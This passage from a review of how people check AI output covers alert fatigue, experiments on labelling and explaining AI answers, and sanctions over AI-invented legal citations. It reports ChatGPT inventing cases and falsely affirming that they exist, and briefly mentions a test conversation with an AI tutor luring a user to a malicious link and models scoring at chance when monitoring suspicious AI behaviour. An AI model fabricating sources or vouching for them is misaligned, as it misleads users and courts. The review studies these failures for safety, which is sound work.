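Drug alerts seem worth having even with so many overrides. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review, found moderately strong evidence linking the alerts to fewer medication errors.

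The hospital percentages don't apply to co-audit tools. A drug alert flags the doctor's own decision, while a co-audit tool flags something an AI produced, which the reviewer may be less inclined to defend. But false alarms are common in both settings because both kinds of tool check for rare faults.

### Why rare faults produce so many false alarms

In the earlier spreadsheet example, 20 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, and a tool with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 5% of the sound outputs had a precision of 27%. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of them instead, it would raise 98 false alarms alongside its 18 correct flags, and its precision would fall to about 16%.

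A perfect reviewer would dismiss 98 of those 116 flags, or 84%. That is slightly more than the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts. A careless reviewer who dismissed the same share at random would reject about 15 of the 18 correct flags.

The general formula is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of outputs that are faulty, r is recall and f is the share of sound outputs that the tool flags. If a better model cut the share of faulty outputs from 2% to 0.5%, the same tool's precision would drop from 16% to about 4%. The reviewer would have better material to check but would find the tool more annoying.

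Most tools give each output some kind of score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The next table shows what happens as the threshold rises, starting from the tool with 98 false alarms. It assumes that the scores of sound and faulty outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width:

| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed faults | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 98 | 2 | 16% |
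| Medium | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| High | 10 | 5 | 10 | 67% |

The low threshold is best if the human reviewer acts on every correct flag. But suppose the reviewer acts on 40% of correct flags at the low threshold, 80% at the medium one and 90% at the high one. The reviewer would then stop about seven faults at the low threshold, 11 at the medium one and nine at the high one, so the medium threshold would be best. These response rates are invented, but a team could measure its own by seeding errors and trying different thresholds. This would also show whether people are starting to ignore a noisy AI reviewer.

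Some hospitals sort alerts by severity instead of applying one threshold to all of them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that uses three alert levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription in 96.9% of cases, warnings in 54.2% and reminders in 0.99%.

The levels covered different problems, so the gap doesn't show that stronger labels are more persuasive. But reminders made up 42% of alerts, and the hospital displayed about 100 reminders for every prescription that a reminder stopped. Moving doubtful flags to a lower level may protect the important ones, but reviewers are unlikely to act on the flags at that level.

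### Machine-learning filters for drug alerts

A fixed rule triggers the same alert for every patient who takes the same two drugs. A machine-learning filter can also use the patient's history and test results, so it may remove false alarms without losing as many correct warnings. One hospital study estimated that such a filter could cut medication alerts by 54%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*.

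A drop in alerts doesn't show that a filter removed the right ones. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, filtering reduced alerts from a median of 74 per patient per day to five, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had also removed warnings about patients who were getting worse.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel adopted a machine-learning system called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescribing.

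The last two ratios probably describe shares of alerts, not totals. If so, suppose the old system had raised 10,000 alerts and doctors had changed the prescription after 5% of them, or 500 times. MedAware would have raised about 100 alerts, leading to about 40 changes. Each alert would be far more useful, but the number of changes would fall by more than 90%. Whether patients would be worse off depends on how many of the lost changes mattered. The comparison is also complicated because MedAware does more than filter existing alerts. In a separate study at two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts.

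Developers of these filters also have to choose what the model should learn. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), researchers there trained a model on two years of alert records, and it accurately predicted which alerts clinicians would dismiss. They examined the model's reasoning and used it to suggest better alert rules, rather than simply hiding those alerts.

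That extra step matters because some past dismissals were mistakes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true warnings. A filter that hides whatever people usually dismiss could make those mistakes permanent. So could an AI code reviewer trained to make only the comments developers accept.

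There is little evidence from randomised trials. In a pilot covering 9,270 hospital admissions, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested SmartAlert, a machine-learning alert that discourages repeat blood tests when the result is unlikely to have changed. SmartAlert adds a new alert rather than filtering drug warnings. Filters that learn from clinicians' responses have been shown only to be feasible at single sites, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

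### Switching patches after learning who wrote them

False alarms give reviewers a reason to distrust a tool, but some may distrust AI-written work without finding anything wrong with it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* by changing what people believed about a piece of code without changing the code.

The experiment involved 125 people: 111 Master's students and 14 professionals in software development and security. Each person looked at four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs. For each, they compared two patches (small code changes that fix the problem), chose the better one and explained why.

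GPT-4o wrote one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers checked by hand that they worked. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a human had written one of the two patches. In half the cases this was the chosen patch, and in the other half it was the rejected one. Participants could then switch patches.

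After excluding people who failed most of the attention checks or didn't consent to the use of their answers, Iannone and colleagues analysed 372 choices by 79 students and the 14 professionals:

| | Switched when told their choice was human-made | Switched when told their choice was AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
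| Everyone | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

Some people would have switched anyway after a second look, so the difference between the two columns, about 11 percentage points overall, is a better estimate of the label's effect. That difference could reflect distrust of AI, extra confidence in people, or both, because one patch was always labeled as written by AI and the other as written by a person.

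There were too few professionals for their identical rates to be very reassuring. If their true rate of switching away from "AI" patches matched the students', there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing two or fewer switches in 28 choices. Earlier experiments by Ryan and colleagues, which Iannone and colleagues cite, also give reason for caution. Expert programmers in those experiments preferred human-written fixes, while novices were more willing to accept automatic ones.

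Participants mentioned origin in 101 of the 372 explanations of their final choice. Those who mentioned it switched 18.8% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the rest. In 36 answers, participants wrote that origin made no difference to them, and none of them switched. Others argued that a human would know the software better or have more experience with real code. One participant switched because they didn't know how well someone had prompted the AI.

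Such reasons can be sensible when a reviewer can't judge the code, because its origin is then some evidence of quality. But these participants had already compared the patches and picked one, and the label added no information about what the code did.

Participants in the experiment chose between two sound fixes, so nobody who switched left a vulnerability open. At work, the alternative to an AI-written patch may be a worse patch or none at all. People might reject fewer sound fixes when the alternative is an open vulnerability, or more when they can ask a colleague to write another.

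### AI labels among professional developers

A much larger experiment found no penalty for disclosing AI use. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied the author's job title and whether the accompanying message disclosed AI use.

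Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. However, engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a colleague with a junior job title had written it. The experiment could therefore detect bias from at least one kind of label.

The researchers didn't ask reviewers whether they noticed the AI disclosure, so it is less certain that everyone did. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 without it, so at least some noticed it. If many others missed it, the experiment would have underestimated any bias.

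Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye tracking to study how reviewers respond to code labelled as AI-generated. They showed 32 software practitioners four Python files adapted from code people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, but showed each label to only some of the participants.

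Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements didn't change. Shorter movements usually indicate closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

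Distrust may not explain all of the extra time. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Khojah and colleagues had inserted faults into the files but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful.

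The interviews suggest how an AI label could lead someone to reject sound code. A game developer said that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but would immediately seem odd if an AI wrote it. The label could make other participants less suspicious of the logic, because they trusted AI more than people to get it right and looked mainly for problems of style.

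### What could reconcile the results

Butler and colleagues offer two explanations for why they found no penalty when earlier researchers had. One is that their participants were familiar with AI, since 97.8% used it to write code. They cite a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, with almost none from those who had.

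Familiarity may not fully explain the students' behaviour. Iannone and colleagues didn't report how often participants used AI, and many computer science students probably use it regularly. In 13 experiments that Butler and colleagues also discuss, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The effect was smaller but still present among people who favoured technology.

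The other explanation is accountability. The Microsoft engineers read that a named colleague had used AI as a tool, so a person was still responsible for the code. Iannone's participants learned that an AI had written the whole patch. A reviewer might accept code from a colleague who used AI but be wary of a patch written entirely by AI.

The participants' tasks also differed between experiments. A slight preference is enough to make someone switch between two similar patches, but it might barely change a rating on a five-point scale. Iannone and colleagues announced the origin on a separate page and immediately invited people to reconsider, which made the origin hard to miss and may have suggested that it should matter, whereas Butler's disclosure was one part of a short message. Khojah's participants looked at code for longer, but people can do that and still approve it.

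None of the three experiments measured under-reliance directly. Doing so would require randomly assigning labels to a mix of sound and faulty patches and counting how many of each kind reviewers rejected. If an AI label made reviewers reject more of both kinds, it would increase under-reliance while reducing over-reliance. Whether the label was worthwhile would then depend on how common the faults were and how much harm they could do.

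Hiding the origin of code until reviewers have formed a view may not prevent the bias. Iannone and colleagues tried this, and students still switched their view when they learned the origin. Hiding it until the decision is final should work better, but reviewers would lose information that some of them use well. Khojah and colleagues suggest keeping the prompt available on demand, so reviewers can check what the author asked for without seeing it beside every line.

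## Explanations, sources and uncertainty marks as aids to checking

Making reviewers more suspicious of AI output can reduce over-reliance, but it can also make them reject correct output more often. A better aid would help them tell which output is correct. Gordon and colleagues introduced co-audit in 2023, and the aids they proposed included showing the reasoning, citing sources, marking uncertainty and stating what a tool covers. Researchers have since tested versions of all four, mostly on members of the public who answered questions with an AI's help.

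### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

To separate the effects of explanations and sources, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. An invented AI model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The participants then gave their own answers:

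| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones when the answers came without an explanation or sources. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

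Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and seemed to increase agreement with right ones, although that increase could have been due to chance.

The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with sources and explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Adding explanations to a good model's answers could therefore improve people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's remaining mistakes.

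Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Some participants also treated the mere presence of links as a sign that an answer was credible. That did little harm here because the links were real and mostly accurate, but invented or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer more convincing.

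Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. With only three such questions, some of this difference could come from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which might help the many people who missed or ignored them.

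### Evidence on the same screen

People open evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two evidence documents beside each verdict before choosing either to use it or to do more research.

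Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and its certainty score restated. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But 55% to 57% of people with explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without. An explanation can save reading time, but it can also stop people from noticing what it left out.

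The 35.7% isn't comparable with the rates in Kim's experiment, because Warren's participants could reject a verdict by asking for more research, while Kim's could reject one only by committing to the opposite answer. Warren's experiment also can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance, because every participant had access to it.

People with easy access to evidence may still judge it poorly. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

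### Why some explanations help

Explanations may fail because reading them is no easier than doing the task, or because they don't help people find the mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

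chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, a check would reveal 80% of the mistakes, and catching a mistake saves an hour of fixing it later. A check then saves about five minutes on average, so a reviewer would do better to skip a source that takes 20 minutes to read, but a link to the relevant sentence could be worth opening. An explanation that only makes the answer sound better makes it seem less likely to be wrong without making it easier to check.

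Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort, but not in small or medium ones. Paths that were easier to check reduced over-reliance more. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to use because people had to trace them through the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that they can check more carefully when they have more reason to.

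Mazes are an unusually favourable test because the highlighted path always exposed the AI's mistake. But a chatbot's explanation can be fluent, consistent and wrong, and the reader may need another source to discover the error. In Kim's experiment, explanations made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when Theta was wrong (28%, down from 65%). The explanations seem to have satisfied people without helping them check the answer.

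*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly argues that explanations are useful only if they help people verify an answer. In most tasks, no explanation makes verification easy. This may also be why the developers in Tufano's study saved no time when given a complete list of faults. For some faults, a failing test could work more like the highlighted path, because the developer can run it and see the result.

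### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Disclaimers and uncertainty marks aim to tell people when to be careful, but they often don't show them how to check. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested both with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographs of jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answer. The advice came in one of four forms:

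- **Plain advice** gave an answer with an explanation.
- **A disclaimer** added a reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighted uncertainty** marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **An implicit answer** gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported.

These were the results on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

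| Form of advice | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 48% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 42% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance. They also seemed to increase under-reliance, but those increases could have been chance.

Bo and colleagues measured how well people told right advice from wrong by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the LSAT questions, but none of the three remedies significantly improved it on the jar estimates.

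The evidence that the disclaimer helped is weak. Its result was the only significant one among 12 comparisons of this ratio, and chance alone could easily produce one or more. The test also used only two LSAT questions. People who see the same disclaimer beside every answer at work may soon stop reading it, much as doctors can start ignoring frequent drug alerts.

Bo and colleagues based their uncertainty highlighting on the probability that a language model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. The highlighting was dark where this probability was below about 37% and lighter where it was below about 61%. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it can also occur when there are several good ways to phrase the sentence. Participants knew the highlighting meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it.

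### When confidence is misleading

Even a clear confidence score helps only if it tends to be higher for right answers. Warren's participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5% of those with low ones. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones.

A model's confidence scores can be informative on some tasks and useless on others. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini's confidence with its accuracy. On a mixed set of questions, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. When the task was to read a conversation and decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, this was true only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

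Uncertainty marks based on those scores would lead reviewers to check the wrong places. Adjusting the scores so that their average matched the model's accuracy wouldn't solve this, because the scores still wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Saying where an AI tends to fail

Specific warnings may work better than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false AI answers and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people in three fields identify its mistakes and rely on it more appropriately.

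This result gives some support to the proposal that a co-audit tool should state what it covers. For example, a spreadsheet tool could display a notice that it checks for empty cells but not for wrong units, so that reviewers don't take a lack of warnings as evidence that the units are right. However, Cabrera's descriptions were of the AI that gave the advice, and reviewers might pay less attention to a description of the tool that checks that advice.

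Most of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. That makes it hard to tell why a warning works. It may prompt people to check sources, so they can reject wrong answers and keep right ones, or it may only make them suspicious, in which case they may reject right answers too.

### Showing two possible answers

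A tool can also express uncertainty by showing more than one answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. The results cover 122 questions:

| | Correct without help | Correct with two suggestions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
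| Model's own answer was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

The 17.4-point gain was statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain could have been due to chance. When the model's own answer was wrong, participants still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of these cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But the suggestions don't seem to have made people worse on questions the model got wrong, since most people also got those wrong alone. The experiment also doesn't clearly show that the suggestions helped less when the model was wrong, because a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

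The results on individual questions fit fairly well with the idea that the effort of checking affects whether suggestions help. Suggestions helped when a question was about a long text, because people could look for the passage that would confirm or rule out an answer. On tedious logic problems, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working out the answer. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

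Xu and colleagues tested another aid, which broke each question into smaller steps and gave people the steps the model was unsure about. It helped with questions that required looking up several facts but failed on every question about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, but the model broke the conversation into 10 questions about gardening, so people reviewing those steps would not have been asked about the link.

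### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions, in which people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants did as follows at identifying the ingredient:

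| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI advice with an explanation | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but people still did much better on these questions with no AI. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait briefly.

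Overall, people identified the ingredient correctly about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, people must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions was roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoyed demanding mental work benefited more from them, which suggests that the designs might help a tired or reluctant reviewer less.

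Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing as a remedy that improved reliance and showing an AI's uncertainty as one that had no effect, but they cite only one experiment for each. Answering before seeing the AI's advice also has limits. All of Bo's participants did this on LSAT questions, and those who then saw plain advice still switched to the AI's answer more than half the time when it was wrong and differed from their own.

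### How a remedy can cause other failures

The implicit answers in Bo's jar task show how reducing over-reliance can create other problems. GPT-4o's advice explained how to estimate the number of beans but left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves to find the suggested number. Counting any move towards that number as reliance, the results were:

| | Ignored advice that would have helped | Followed advice that did not help |
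|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 9% | 85% |
| Implicit answer | 33% | 57% |

Both changes were statistically significant. With a stricter definition that counted only people who adopted almost exactly the suggested number, over-reliance hardly changed.

Suppose a tool used at work gives 100 pieces of advice that conflict with the reviewer's first judgement, and 90 are good. If reviewers reacted as these participants did, leaving out the answer would stop them from following about three bad pieces of advice but lead them to ignore about 22 more good ones. It would be worthwhile only if following a bad piece of advice did about eight times as much damage as ignoring a good one.

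People also spent nearly twice as long on the implicit advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. A reviewer who normally has time for 30 pieces of advice might get through only 15 and have to rush or skip the rest. This remedy is easier to justify for a few outputs where a mistake would be serious than for everything in the queue.

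## Invented citations in court filings

When several people handle a document, each can assume that someone else has checked it. Courts address this by holding lawyers responsible for what they sign. Since 2023, judges have applied that rule to filings that cite cases an AI system invented, and some of their decisions record in detail who checked what.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the treaty that governs international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

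According to Judge Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz turned to ChatGPT because his firm had limited access to federal cases. He assumed it was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue his side, then asked for supporting cases, and ChatGPT made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result on 1 March.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca swore to them without asking any questions. One excerpt, *Varghese*, began as a lawsuit over a man's death and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz first admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had supplied the cases.

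Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. Gordon and colleagues used this exchange as their example of a failed check, but it's unclear whether Schwartz relied on the answer. In his first sworn statement, he implied that ChatGPT had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In his second, he said he asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel treated the conflict between the statements as evidence of bad faith.

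Schwartz made one reasonable check when he looked for the full text of *Varghese*, which he couldn't find. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent one. On that account, his mistake was automation bias. Castel instead found that Schwartz had deliberately avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect.

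### Why ChatGPT's second answer was not a check

A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the output is right. ChatGPT writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. It had produced a plausible case name, court and citation without looking anything up, and it seems to have answered the question about *Varghese* in the same way, so a "yes" was likely whether or not the case existed.

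Suppose a draft has 100 citations, 20 of them invented. If a chatbot confirms 76 of the 80 real citations and 18 of the 20 invented ones, 19% of the citations it confirms are invented, barely less than the 20% in the draft. If a database search finds the same 76 real cases but mistakenly matches only one invented citation, the share falls to about 1%.

Searching for a citation can produce a false match because an invented case's citation may point to a real decision. The citation for the invented case *Varghese*, for example, leads to a page in *J.D. v. Azar*. Someone therefore has to read the case, which also shows whether it contains the quotation and supports the argument.

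A chatbot that searches a legal database can provide useful evidence, as long as the lawyer reads the judgment itself. Without access to such a database, asking a chatbot to do more checking can produce more errors. Charlotin, who maintains a database of cases involving invented citations, describes an Indiana plaintiff who got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further invented material.

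### Who answered for the filing

Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. Castel considered the two lawyers and their firm separately:

- **Schwartz, who did the research,** hadn't signed the filing and wasn't admitted to practise in that court. The judge could still sanction him because Rule 11 also covers anyone responsible for a violation.
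- **LoDuca, who signed,** had read the filing for style but hadn't read any of the cases. He trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel held that a poor inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. LoDuca had also lied about being on vacation to get more time.
- **The firm** was jointly responsible because Rule 11 makes firms answer for their lawyers except in exceptional circumstances.

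The lawyers had to pay a joint $5,000 penalty and write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

The judge penalized the lawyers for more than their signatures. Because he had raised the matter himself, he needed to find bad faith, and much of his evidence came from what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after that warning.

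### Two cases in the English High Court

In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which several people had handled false citations (*Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*; Sharp, 2025).

In the first case, a trainee barrister wrote and signed a homeless man's claim against a London council, citing five cases that didn't exist. The law centre that had hired her didn't check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor pointed out the problem, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the errors as "cosmetic" and asked whether the law centre could review it. The centre's supervising solicitor approved the draft, instructing her only to change "I" to "we" and "me" to "we". The reply went out as a joint statement, though nobody at the law centre had found out whether the cases existed.

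The barrister denied using AI to prepare the claim. The court concluded that either she had cited fake cases deliberately or her denial was untrue, but it didn't decide which.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank. The client did legal research with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading the filing. Many of the other cases didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the argument, so a tool that checked only whether a case existed would have missed these errors.

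| Person or organisation | Part in the filing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee barrister | Wrote and signed the homelessness claim | £2,000 in costs and referral to her regulator |
| Law centre | Relied on the barrister's citations | £2,000 in costs |
| Supervising solicitor | Responded inadequately to the council's warning | Referral to his regulator |
| Paralegal | Passed on messages as instructed | Cleared of any fault |
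| Solicitor in the bank case | Used the client's research unchecked | Referral to his regulator |
| Barrister in the bank case | Saw the documents and advised against the application | No referral |

An earlier judge had made the two costs orders. The High Court also found grounds to start contempt proceedings against the trainee barrister but chose not to, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision. It asked her regulator to examine whether her supervisors had met their obligations.

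The court required lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives or official law reports, before using it. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. A tribunal had suggested reducing the risk by telling an AI tool not to answer when unsure and asking it for weaknesses in the argument. Sharp did not think this would materially help, and called checking against an authoritative source the "critical safeguard".

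### Checks by other AI tools

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, a lawyer tried to have AI systems check one another. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) describes how the lawyer improved his brief with ChatGPT, then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. When the opening brief reached the court, 21 of its 23 case quotations were still fabricated.

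Mixon, a managing attorney at that court, concludes that AI cannot verify AI. The case is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it involved only a few general chatbots and one lawyer's brief. A second model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it can also accept a false statement in the draft, as the AI reviewers in Liu and Gao's experiment accepted false assurances about code. Agreement among four chatbots is weak evidence that a citation is accurate if none of them has opened the cited case.

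The court held that lawyers have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite, according to a summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and had its opinion served on his client.

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York decision of February 2026, the lawyer Steven Feldman had filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases didn't exist. He testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the legal research service vLex and a citation checker called Paxton AI. He blamed the tools, saying the automated check had introduced errors that he mistook for corrections.

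Judge Failla didn't believe Feldman's account and found that he had used AI to generate the citations and never verified them. The case therefore doesn't establish that either product failed. But Failla said Feldman would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he hadn't read the cases.

His earlier emails suggest a more ordinary mistake. He told another defendant's lawyer that his tools didn't verify Westlaw citations and hadn't flagged the errors. If so, he knew the tools didn't check those citations and still relied on the lack of warnings. He also asked that lawyer to check his corrected draft, but the lawyer refused.

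Feldman then made two more filings with false citations while the court was considering sanctions. The judge entered default judgment against his client, the most serious consequence in the case, so the company lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. The company had no part in checking the citations, but the judge cited the principle that clients are bound by what their lawyers do.

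### Five signatures and one researcher

More signatures on a filing don't necessarily mean more checking. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed defective filings. Only one had used ChatGPT, and the others didn't know. Judge Julie Robinson held in February 2026 that every signer had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry, meaning none of them could pass it to a colleague. The fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026), and totaled $12,000.

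If five people each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an invented case, at least one would notice it about 97% of the time, but only 50% of the time if four of them relied on the fifth. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that one junior lawyer on the Lexos team had instructions not to review the substance of the filing.

Judges don't always punish every signer equally. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

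### How many cases there are

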